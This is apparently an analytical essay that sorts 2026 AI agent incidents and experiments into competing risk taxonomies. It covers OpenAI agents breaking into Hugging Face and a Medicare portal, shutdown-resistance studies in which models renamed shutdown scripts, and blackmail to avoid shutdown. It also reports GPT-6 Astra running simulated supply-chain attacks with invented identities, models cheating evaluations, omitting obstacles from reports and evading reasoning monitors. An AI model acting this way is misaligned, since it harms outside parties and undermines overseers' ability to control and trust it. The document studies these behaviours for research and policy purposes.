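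The codes for entity, intent and timing are AI, intentional and pre-deployment. "Intentional" applies to the intrusion itself, because the agents expected to gain access to Hugging Face's systems but may not have expected any damage. Pre-deployment is not a perfect fit, since GPT-5.6 Sol was also available to customers, but it is the better choice for this use of the model because the agents in the evaluation had no end users and ran with reduced safeguards. In *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the cybersecurity news outlet The Record quoted Hugging Face's chief executive as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent, which removes the main reason for choosing "human" as the entity.

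Under the three-way scheme, the incident belongs under both faulty delegation and self-originated goals. OpenAI gave agents tasks that may have had no solution and plenty of time to keep trying. After the incident, it tested how often models compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation and found that its standard customer set-up and instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. If the test is whether a clearer instruction would have prevented the harm, this suggests that much of the fault lies in the delegation. However, OpenAI changed the instructions and the software around the model together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The incident also belongs under self-originated goals because OpenAI hadn't asked for the attack.

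Many of the agents that joined in probably got the idea from others. OpenAI's list of causes includes messages that made other models depart from their goals. The agent that first proposed an attack came up with the idea itself. An agent that read about it on the message board got the idea from its environment, as in a prompt injection, except that the message came from another agent instead of a human attacker. The three-way sort has no class for ideas that come from another agent, and a single label for the whole incident hides the difference between the agent that proposed the attack and those that picked up the idea.

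### Tests at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents with safeguards off and internet access on. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so about 8 percent of runs were affected. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate of affected runs in those conditions was probably between 5 and 14 percent. This is the only one of the six cases that includes the number of runs without an incident. The rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because the testers had removed protections that customers normally have.

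An unsanctioned action need not harm anyone. If any of the 19 did cause harm, the 2019 scheme would class it as an accident, because the testers hadn't sought it. The count doesn't distinguish an agent that knows it is crossing a limit from one that has misread the limit, so it leaves open whether the cause was misalignment or mistake, and whether the action was intentional or unintentional. The entity is most plausibly AI, and the timing is pre-deployment, as in the two OpenAI cases.

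The 2023 scheme is just as hard to apply. Switching off safeguards is a normal part of measuring what a model can do, so it is a sign of poor practice only if the testers failed to contain the consequences. Classifying the incident as rogue AI would require evidence of a mechanism such as proxy gaming. Applying the three-way sort requires the exact instructions and a record of what the agents read. With internet access, an agent could have picked up an instruction from a web page, and then the main source would be neither its own aims nor the testers' delegation.

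The result also depends on whether coders classify runs, which gives 10 cases, or actions, which gives 19. If one run contained an honest misunderstanding followed by a deliberate attempt to get round a block, the two methods would give different proportions of mistakes and misalignment from the same log.

### The six cases side by side

A question mark in this table means that the evidence does not decide the cell. Where "and" connects two classes, both apply.

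| Case | 2019 scheme | 2023 scheme | 2025 scheme | Entity, intent, timing | Three-way agent sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse | Human, intentional, post-deployment | Malicious use |
| Replit deletion | Accident | Organizational risk | Misalignment or mistake (?) | AI, probably unintentional (?), post-deployment | Faulty delegation, through access |
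| Attack on the Matplotlib maintainer | Accident, unless the operator wanted it (?) | Rogue AI, by mechanism, or malicious use (?) | Misalignment or misuse (?) | AI or human (?), intentional, post-deployment | Self-originated goal or malicious use (?) |
| Medicare portal | Accident | Organizational risk and rogue AI, by mechanism | Misalignment | AI, intentional, pre-deployment | Self-originated goal or faulty delegation (?) |
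| Hugging Face intrusion | Accident | Organizational risk and rogue AI, by mechanism | Misalignment | AI, intentional, pre-deployment | Self-originated goal and faulty delegation |
| AI Security Institute tests | Accident, if harm followed | Organizational risk or rogue AI (?) | Misalignment or mistake (?) | AI, intent unclear (?), pre-deployment | Faulty delegation or self-originated goal (?) |

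The schemes agree on the espionage case and disagree on the other five. They agree because each has a category for harm that a person intends, and there is good evidence that someone intended this harm. The agent did most of the work, but its autonomy made little difference to the classification. The schemes would also agree on the Matplotlib case if investigators found a message in which the operator ordered the attack.

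The 2019 column is the easiest to fill in because, when nobody's malice explains a harm, the scheme leaves only one class besides structure. Twelve of the table's thirty cells have a question mark, but only one is in the 2019 column, and it concerns the operator's wishes, not the agent. However, the scheme puts a recoverable database deletion in the same class as an intrusion into another company's systems.

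The other schemes divide these accidents by different distinctions. For the Replit deletion, the main one is between breaking a rule and knowing what damage will follow. An agent can break a rule without foreseeing the damage, and the 2025 scheme and the intent variable both concern the harm or the outcome. For the Matplotlib attack, the classification depends first on whether a human or the agent chose it. Knowing more about the model's internal processes would help classify the Replit deletion but might not help with the Matplotlib attack, for which messages between the operator and the agent would be more useful.

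The Medicare and Hugging Face cases each fall fairly clearly into one class under the 2025 scheme, but into two under the 2023 scheme. Shah and colleagues classify incidents by what explains the agent's conduct. Hendrycks and colleagues also have a class for harms an organization could have prevented, and OpenAI's monitoring was weak in both cases. An incident can easily involve both a misaligned agent and a careless company, so the overlap is a problem only for someone who has to count each incident once.

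The three-way sort depends on whether the agent's harmful step was part of the task it received. OpenAI didn't ask agents to enter the Medicare portal or Hugging Face, but it created conditions in which they could do so, and customers' instructions and software seem to make such steps much rarer. People also dispute whether choosing a forbidden step amounts to the agent having an aim of its own. The AI Security Institute's figures fit almost any of these divisions because they count unsanctioned actions without recording the agents' reasons or the wording of their tasks.

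The US agencies' definition of a control incident avoids some of this disagreement because it covers any significant action by an agent that nobody directed and that crossed an operator's limit. The Replit deletion meets this definition whether or not the agent foresaw the loss, and the Hugging Face intrusion meets it too. The Medicare breach probably does as well. The explicit refusals in that case came from the portal, not from OpenAI, so we have to infer that OpenAI's implicit limits included staying out of restricted government systems. That inference seems safe given what the company has said since.

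None of the six cases falls under structural risk in the 2019 or 2025 sense, or under AI race in the 2023 scheme, partly because of how the cases became known. An investigator can reconstruct a break-in from the logs of one agent or one company, but not a harm like the one in version 6 of the retention example. The lack of structural cases here is therefore not evidence that they are rare.

The cases aren't fully independent either, because one of the six led to the discovery of another. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs and found the Medicare breach. Anthropic also searched its records after that intrusion. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told Australian legislators that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no similar cases on Australian sites, according to Infobae. The two companies searched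 different records from different models, so we can't tell from these results whose agents cause more harm.

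## Whether an agent's own aims are a separate source of harm

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to, and METR and OpenAI both think they did it to get a good score. Taxonomies differ on whether the agents themselves count as a source of such harm. Most include harm that comes from an agent's own aims or choices, while the 2019 taxonomy counts it among accidents. Some critics think the fault always lies with the people who set the task or built the system, so there is no separate source to classify.

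### The view that only people are at fault

An essay that ran in The Guardian and then, in October 2026, on the blog Crooked Timber makes the best case for this view. It responds to the OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare statistics portal. When outages at the telephone companies Telstra and Optus left many Australians unable to reach the emergency number, nobody blamed the companies' computers. In the 1960s, "the computer made a mistake" was a routine excuse, until everyone learned that the mistake was in the program or the data. The essay argues that people should make the same adjustment for agents. If someone asks an agent for statistics on medicines and it breaks into a government site, either the person who wrote the prompt or the company that produced the software made a mistake and should pay for the damage.

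If nobody can work out whether the developer or the operator was responsible, the essay proposes joint and several liability, which makes each liable for the full loss. If an agent does $900,000 of damage, the victim can collect the full amount from either one, and the two can then argue about how to split it. If the operator is a hobbyist with no money, the developer pays. The victim doesn't have to prove anything about the inside of a model.

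Such a rule could partly fill a gap in criminal law. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the person or company behind it, which is very difficult if the agent did something they neither directed nor foresaw. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* adds that politicians needn't decide whether an agent has gone rogue. They only have to make the right people liable, who will then have to find out what went wrong.

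This seems right about liability, but the agent may still contribute something worth classifying, as the Crooked Timber essay itself suggests. It argues that the whole point of giving a program a task is for it to get around obstacles, so an agent will treat any outside constraint as another obstacle. It therefore calls guardrails naive and predicts that companies will mostly have to remove abilities such as logging in with passwords or making payments. If agents do behave this way, they will cause harm even when operators write careful rules. Someone choosing remedies would want to know which harms arise this way, whoever is liable for them.

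The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about responsibility from nearly the opposite premise. It compares blaming a model to blaming a bullet for a shooting, and says that an agent will naturally act as though hacking were correct if nobody told it not to hack. On this account, people set the parameters badly, so presumably they could set them well. The two writers therefore disagree about whether telling the agent not to hack would have helped, which experiments can address.

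### Three things people mean by an agent's own aims

Arguments about rogue agents tend to run three questions together:

- **Stable aim:** does the agent have an aim of its own that it keeps from one task to the next?
- **Awareness:** does the agent register that an action is unwanted?
- **Unwanted route:** does the agent pursue an aim that somebody gave it, by means that nobody wanted?

The answers can differ for the same agent. A coding agent that tidies up every file it touches, whatever the task, has something like a stable aim, though its users may welcome this. A simple program that tries fifty messages and keeps the one that prevents the most cancellations takes an unwanted route without registering anything. In version 4 of the retention example, the agent takes an unwanted route and registers that it is breaking a rule, but nothing suggests a stable aim, since it is only trying to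 reduce cancellations as instructed.

| Scheme | Relevant class | What the class depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Accident | None of the three, only whether a person intended the harm |
| 2023 | Rogue AI | A stable aim for goal drift; an unwanted route for proxy gaming and for much power-seeking |
| 2025 | Misalignment | Awareness, in that scheme's broad sense of knowing |
| Entity, intent and timing | AI, intentional | Whether the system expected the outcome, even if it had no idea that anyone objected |
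| Three-way sort | Self-originated goal | A stable aim, or an unwanted route if intermediate aims count |
| US agencies' definition | Control incident | An unwanted route that nobody directed and that crosses an operator's limit |

Most claims about the incidents of 2026 concern agents pursuing assigned aims in unwanted ways. According to IT Brief UK, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attributed unsanctioned behaviour in its own tests to the agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that cheats is still pursuing the aim of the test, but it reaches the score in a way the testers didn't want.

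Such cases involve self-originated goals only if intermediate aims count. The Medicare agent set out to get into a server, but only to find figures it had been sent to find. Dana McKay, an academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that calling the agent "misaligned" was a bit disingenuous, because developers program models to overcome obstacles. Her objection counts against the claim that the agent had a stable aim. It is weaker against the 2025 scheme, in which a harmful habit learned in training is a standard example of misalignment.

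What an agent knew is often harder to establish than the route by which it caused harm. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In its set-up, Anthropic's partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may attack someone's server without knowing that the server is real. In AISI's July tests, by contrast, the internet access and the missing safeguards were deliberate, and Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents then attacked real targets. That may be so, but behaviour that is predictable from the set-up can still have its source in the agent, just as a borrower's lie comes from the borrower even if the bank predicted that some borrowers would lie.

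### Models that resisted shutdown

Self-preservation would be a good candidate for a stable aim, and researchers have tested it with an experiment simple enough to repeat. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a testing organization, first reported results in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), describes the fullest version. Thirteen models were each given a list of maths problems and had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would trigger a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

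OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when the researchers explained that compliance mattered even if it interfered with the task. Its resistance fell to 2 percent only when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

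Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 reply, tests a more mundane explanation: the models had two conflicting instructions, and it was unclear which took priority. The researchers rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 episodes with each wording. They counted anything except immediately running the command as non-compliance, even a brief look around the file system, so their rates are not comparable with Palisade's.

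| What the user's message told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions, and the model should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, and the developer will wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |

The last two wordings also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini over 500 samples. In the 16 percent of episodes where Gemini disobeyed the plain warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its work. Gemini sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run. Its reasoning also often expressed doubt that the situation was real, and in 89 percent of those episodes it included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

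The investigators also removed the conflict by returning to the original wording and asking the models to shut down only after they had submitted their answers. All three models complied every time.

Palisade's clearer prompts had not worked as well, and they again left some resistance when the Google DeepMind team tried them in its own set-up. Exact wording therefore matters a great deal, and resistance that survives one attempt at clarity may disappear with a better one. The perfect record also doesn't rule out rare disobedience, even in this one situation. A model with a chance $p$ of disobeying in each run would get through 1,000 independent runs without doing so with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is still 5 percent when $p$ is about 0.003, or 3 runs per thousand.

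### How a clear instruction can hide an aim

A rough model helps to show what these experiments measured. Let $t$ be the pull towards finishing the assigned task, $s$ any pull towards staying in operation for its own sake, and $c$ the weight the model gives to the instruction to allow shutdown. The model resists when

$$t + s > c$$

A clearer instruction raises $c$. If resistance stops, $c$ has become larger than $t + s$, but we learn little about $s$ alone. Asking for shutdown after the task is finished brings $t$ close to zero. The models complied then too, so $s$ is smaller than the weight of an ordinary request, though it could still be above zero. To test for it directly, one would give a model no unfinished task and no instruction about shutdown, and leave it an easy way to avoid being switched off.

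The Google DeepMind team accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation could remain, and claims only that this experiment is too noisy to detect one. The evidence supports this careful conclusion.

A commenter thought the reply had missed the point. Current models give a lot of weight to explicit instructions, the commenter argued, so changing the prompt can probably fix any particular bad behaviour. But almost any task gives an agent reasons to do things people don't want, and nobody can list all those things in advance. For example, an instruction that makes an agent accept shutdown wouldn't stop it from reporting its user to the government. One of the investigators answered that the experiment showed only a narrow kind of reasoning ("if I am switched off now, I can't finish this task") and gave no evidence of a general drive to survive. The commenter replied that this narrow reasoning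 had been the worry all along, because a system that thinks harder will find that staying on helps with more and more tasks.

The investigator and the commenter are answering different questions. The investigator is right that the experiment gives little evidence of a stable aim. The commenter is worried about unwanted routes, which an agent can take without a stable aim. In the model, $t$ is dangerous enough without $s$.

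Thorstad thinks this worry also needs more support. Staying in operation may help with one of an agent's goals, but an agent can have several, including respect for what people want. Whether it resists shutdown depends on how it weighs them, which the general argument doesn't establish. He adds that the shutdown study involved a single task in which no one could be significantly harmed, and that the problem was mostly with one of the thirteen models. The last point holds only for the runs with an added instruction. Without one, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

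The Google DeepMind investigators classify the behaviour as accident risk rather than misalignment. They use "misalignment" to mean a model pursuing its own agenda, which is narrower than its meaning in the company's 2025 scheme, even though the scheme's first author, Rohin Shah, suggested the investigation. Under that scheme, a model that disables a shutdown script against its user's instruction to allow shutdown could well be misaligned, because its training led it to rank the maths problems above the instruction. So even people who work together can classify the same behaviour differently, depending on which of the three questions they are asking.

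### Blackmail, sabotage and the problem of searching

Anthropic's 2025 experiments provide better evidence of awareness. In the best-known one, Claude 4 could read a fictional company's e-mails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of Anthropic's account. Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to do such things, including corporate espionage. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion.

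If that reading is correct, these models recognised that they were doing harm, so the behaviour counts as misalignment in the 2025 scheme and as intentional in the scheme that classifies risks by entity, intent and timing. It is less clear that they had a stable aim. A model that blackmails someone to avoid shutdown may value its own survival or may want to continue its work. Anthropic described the models as facing obstacles to their goals.

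At the time, Anthropic knew of no case outside experiments in which an agent had acted against its employer. Agents have since broken into real systems, but mostly to get past something that blocked a task, which is rather different.

AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* (2026) acknowledges a general criticism of this research, that when people search for situations in which a model behaves badly, finding one is little evidence of how common the behaviour is. The institute responded by varying situations systematically. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, measured how twelve features of a model's environment change its rate of unsanctioned behaviour. Some of the largest effects came from the goal in the instructions, conflicts between goals, and an explicit request not to act in ways people would disapprove of. This fits the shutdown results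 in that instructions matter a lot across many situations, though an average effect doesn't show that good instructions would bring the rate to zero.

Other AISI researchers looked for something closer to a stable aim. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and confirmed no cases. Two Claude models often refused to engage with some of the work, but they refused openly, which isn't sabotage.

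Models have reportedly protected other models from shutdown, sometimes without any incentive in their instructions. If these reports hold up, they would be stronger evidence that an agent's own aims are a separate source of harm, because saving another model usually doesn't help with the assigned task. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* treats this behavior as a third stage after self-preservation and blackmail. The paper uses the stages to organize the findings and doesn't show that one leads to the next.

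*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) has a separate class, the "agentic insider threat", for harm without an outside adversary. It compares such an agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the company's goals, passes every security check and does good work until something unusual happens. By the survey's definition, the agent behaves correctly in every evaluation and goes wrong only in use. No test before release could therefore find a member of the class, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face don't belong to it, because they misbehaved during an evaluation.

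### The simulated attacks of September 2026

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports on AISI's most recent large test, which used a simulation so that nobody outside could get hurt. AISI gave models a security test to run and checked whether they attacked software outside the test's scope. In a supply chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in a program that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI tested Astra before its public release and with the filters against cyberattacks switched off, so these aren't rates for ordinary customers.

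According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the model then proposed attacking targets that weren't part of the test. It chose a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and invented identities to submit the code under. It used some identities to make harmless contributions first, to win the simulated reviewer's trust, and others to post supportive comments. The reviewer approved the code.

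This was plainly an unwanted route to an assigned aim. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did, so it apparently registered that the step needed approval. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as a yes, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a person. In other cases it reasoned that the attack wasn't dangerous or that nobody had forbidden it. A person who behaved like this would seem to know that asking for permission mattered and to be looking for a way to proceed. But Astra may also have recognized that it was in a simulation, a possibility AISI calls the main limitation of its results. An agent that thinks its targets aren't real has less reason to regard an attack as unwanted.

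The automated reply, "Use your best judgement", is a poor answer to someone who has asked whether to attack a stranger's software, and any operator who gave it would bear much of the blame. So in the three-way sort, those runs involve faulty delegation as well as an aim that Astra came up with.

According to Help Net Security, AISI then made the instructions stricter and limited the test to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. This counts against the Irish Times' version of the humans-only view, which holds that the agent lacked only a clear prohibition. It fits Crooked Timber's version better, though "occasionally" suggests that the new limits often worked.

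### Systematic or incoherent failures

An attack in three runs out of ten could come from a consistent tendency or from something closer to noise. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) proposes a way to tell these apart, by splitting a model's error over repeated attempts into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose six reminders is the right number to send a customer. An agent that always sends twelve has a bias of 6 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 36. An agent that sends none half the time and twelve the other half averages six, so it has no bias and its error of 36 is all variance. The paper calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". Failures that come mostly from bias look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, while those that come mostly from variance look more like industrial accidents.

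The paper takes its name from the theory that more intelligent systems behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal. In one artificial environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. If real agents followed this pattern, the failures of the most capable ones would resemble a series of blunders more than a rebellion, and the 2019 scheme's word "accident" would still describe them fairly well.

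However, the measure doesn't transfer easily to whole incidents. If an agent attacks in a share $p$ of runs and the right number of attacks is zero, then the squared bias is $p^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, and the total error is $p$. The incoherent share, which is the variance divided by the total error, is therefore $1-p$. This is 71 percent for Astra, which attacked in 29.2 percent of runs, and 94 percent for Sol, which attacked in 6.3 percent. Any behaviour that occurs in fewer than half of runs counts as mostly incoherent, even if the agent acts coherently in each of those runs, following a patient plan with false identities and a cover story.

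A large bias doesn't prove that an agent has an aim either. A model that always misreads the same bank notice makes a consistent error without having an aim. Separating bias from variance is most useful as a first check, because a stable aim is a poor explanation for unwanted actions that lead toward a different outcome each time.

### Whether newer models change the picture

The shutdown experiments used models from 2025, which are now well behind the newest ones. For newer models, OpenAI's results differ from AISI's. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites another OpenAI test, in which Sol went beyond the authorized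 target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulation, Astra completed more than four times as many attacks as Sol.

Skill may be part of the explanation. As an invented example, suppose one model starts an attack in 40 percent of runs and succeeds in 15 percent of those, so it completes an attack in 6 percent of runs. A more careful and more capable model that starts an attack in only 32 percent of runs, but succeeds in 90 percent of those, completes one in about 29 percent of runs. Completed attacks can therefore increase while the inclination to attack declines. Skill probably doesn't explain everything, because AISI also found lesser attack activities, such as creating fake identities, more often with Astra. Models can also behave differently in different situations, so a model that stays in scope on one company's test may not do so on another's.

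OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model didn't quite meet the standard for staying within scope and authorization or for reporting its work to the user. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model matches GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it is more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, shows more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests is better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

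None of this is new evidence that models have a stable aim. Models still take unwanted routes often enough that a developer shelved a flagship model over them. The main change is that it is becoming harder to study what models know when they act. In several of the cases above, researchers determined this by reading what the models wrote before acting. That method becomes less reliable as models learn to recognize tests or to write reasoning that a monitor will pass.

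### What clearer instructions can reveal

The most informative simple test is still to check whether the behaviour stops after a clearer instruction. It distinguishes between the two versions of the humans-only view and needs no access to a model's internals, but no result settles the question completely.

| Result of a clearer instruction | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour stops | Better delegation can prevent this behaviour | Whether a weaker aim remains, and whether an operator should have thought of the instruction |
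| It becomes rarer but continues | The wording explains part of it | Whether the rest comes from remaining ambiguity or from an agent that ranks the task above the rule |
| It doesn't change | Vague wording wasn't the cause | Whether the agent still had the rule in its context, and whether it believed it |
| It stops, but another unwanted route appears | The tendency is wider than one gap in the instructions | Whether the tendency serves each assigned task or an aim of the agent's own |

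Gemini, o3 and o4-mini gave the first result in the shutdown experiment, and GPT-6 Astra gave the second in AISI's simulation. The commenter on Google DeepMind's reply predicts the fourth, which needs more testing. Researchers would have to keep watching for other unwanted behaviour after fixing the one they started with.

Hindsight biases the test toward blaming the instructions instead of the agent. After almost any incident, someone can write an instruction that would have prevented it. "Do not break into government servers" might have stopped the Medicare breach, but few people would think of saying this to a research assistant. A fairer test would be to have, say, ten experienced operators write instructions for the same task without knowing what went wrong, and then run the agent many times under each set. If the break-ins disappeared under nine of the ten sets, the original instruction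 was unusually poor, and faulty delegation would be the right class. If they continued under most of the sets, ordinary care in writing instructions would not be enough to prevent them, and it would make sense to look for the source in the agent.

### What would settle the dispute

No experiment could show that people aren't responsible for the harm, because even an agent with a stable aim of its own would have a developer who trained it and an operator who deployed it. But the test with ten operators could show that, for a given agent and task, people's instructions don't explain the harm.

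To find a stable aim, researchers would have to vary the task instead of the instruction. A stable aim should keep appearing in unrelated tasks, even when pursuing it makes the agent do its job worse. An unwanted route to completing a task should change or disappear when the task changes, since an agent translating a novel has no use for a Medicare server. Researchers would also need to check that their method can detect a stable aim, which they could do by training one into a model, such as a preference for acquiring computing power, and seeing whether colleagues who don't know about it can find it.

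Records of ordinary use would help with the problem of models that recognize tests, and Anthropic has shown that large-scale searches are possible. After its four incidents, it scanned transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, which turned up no other case as severe. But that search was for agents that had reached the internet by mistake, so it would have missed an agent that quietly favoured some aim of its own inside systems it had permission to use.

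Establishing awareness would require evidence from inside the model, such as the probes that Shah and colleagues describe, checked against cases where researchers already know what the model had read. Developers are best placed to do this work, but they also have the most to gain from a particular answer, so outside researchers would need the same access.

Whether self-originated goals have caused harm depends on the definition. If intermediate aims count, these goals have already caused harm at Hugging Face and at the Medicare portal. If only stable aims count, nobody has yet documented a clear case outside a laboratory. Anyone who reports a number for this class should therefore say which definition they used, because the same incidents could count as dozens of cases under one and none under the other.

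## Whether competition and organizational failure are separate sources of harm

When an AI agent causes harm, people have usually made it easier, for example by giving the agent too much access or skipping a check, perhaps because a competitor was about to release something. The taxonomies disagree about whether these background causes are separate sources of harm, and some have no category for them.

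### Where the schemes put them

Zwetsloot and Dafoe look for structural causes behind any harm, so the Uber crash can be an accident and still have structural causes. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI races and organizational failure as separate sources of harm, alongside malicious use and rogue AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls a harm structural only if no single change would have prevented it. Slattery and colleagues include competition in their taxonomy of effects, but not among their causal variables, which are entity, intent and timing.

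The three-way classification for agents leaves out competition. It applies the same label, faulty delegation, whether an operator gives an agent too much access because of a deadline or out of ignorance.

Writers soon began to treat the perspective in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 essay as a class of risks. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019), which appeared nine months after the essay, describes systemic risks as those that stem from neither accidents nor malicious use, and calls the AI race itself a systemic risk. But it recommends adding structural policies to those aimed at individual actors, much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did.

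An overview figure for the 2025 scheme lists "incentives, culture, etc." as the key driver of structural risks. A poor safety culture inside one company fits that description, but the harm it causes will often not meet the scheme's definition of a structural risk, because somebody at the company could have prevented it.

### The outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a 13-hour outage involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro affected a service that lets cloud customers track their spending. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which relied on four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" as the best solution. Employees said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the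 second person's approval that is normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said somebody had misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions, and that this could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. It also said it had received no customer inquiries about the outage. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its reply that Kiro had deleted a live environment.

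The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon denied that a second event had affected its cloud business, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in the company. Both sides agree that excessive permissions contributed to the December outage, but they disagree about how much the agent's choice mattered.

Accounts differ on how much Amazon pressed its engineers to use AI. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, writes that the outage came weeks after Amazon told its engineers to do at least 80 percent of each week's work with its own AI tool. The Financial Times's sources described a much weaker target, for 80 percent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Jacobs gives the same version in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*.

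Among 100 engineers who each work 40 hours a week, 80 could meet the weaker target by using AI for one hour each, which is 2 percent of all hours worked. Huang's version would require all 100 to use it for 32 hours each.

The Financial Times doesn't date the target either. Amazon did issue a different instruction a few weeks before the outage. In a memo described in Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025), it recommended Kiro to its engineers and said it didn't plan to support additional coding tools from other companies. Reuters adds that Amazon was fighting a reputation for trailing its rivals in AI tools.

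There is good evidence that Amazon pushed its engineers to use AI, and some evidence that competition was part of the reason. Nobody has shown that this led to the broad permissions or the missing approval. Investigators of the Uber crash found out why the engineers had turned off the brake, but no equivalent explanation from Amazon's engineers is public.

| Scheme | The Amazon outage |
|---|---|
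| 2019 | Accident, with possible structural causes |
| 2023 | Organizational risk, and AI race if competition led to the lapse |
| 2025 | Probably a mistake, and not structural |
| Entity, intent and timing | AI or human, probably unintentional, post-deployment |
| Three-way agent sort | Faulty delegation, through access |

Classifying the outage as a "mistake" or "unintentional" assumes that Kiro didn't expect a long outage. That seems likely, but no published log confirms it. The outage isn't structural by the 2025 test, because narrower permissions or a second approver would probably have prevented it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

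An investigator who takes the 2019 view would also ask whether another team under the same pressure would have done the same. TechTarget gives some reason to think so, quoting the analyst James Andersen, who said that developers are under strain to deliver faster and end up giving AI too much latitude. In a survey of 1,100 developers, 96 percent didn't trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it (adding it to a project). The survey came from SonarSource, which sells a tool for checking code, and it doesn't establish why people skip the check.

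Huang explains the harm without relying on competition. People authorize a task and software checks individual operations, but the damage comes from the operations' combined effect. An agent might get 47 separate approvals without anyone having approved the result. This could also happen at a company with no rivals and plenty of time, so the lack of a check on the combined effect isn't by itself evidence of competitive pressure.

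### One contractor, three developers

The breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 are better evidence that organizational failure is a separate source of harm. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models broke into three organizations' systems during tests run with a contractor, Irregular. The tests were supposed to be closed, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them connected to the internet.

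Anthropic found the breaches in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. It says the companies could have prevented them or made them less likely by checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests, or reviewing transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it concedes that the line isn't sharp. One model, Opus 4.7, recognized in all four of its runs that its target was real and continued anyway. A closed connection would have stopped it from doing damage but wouldn't have changed how it acts when it realizes a target is real.

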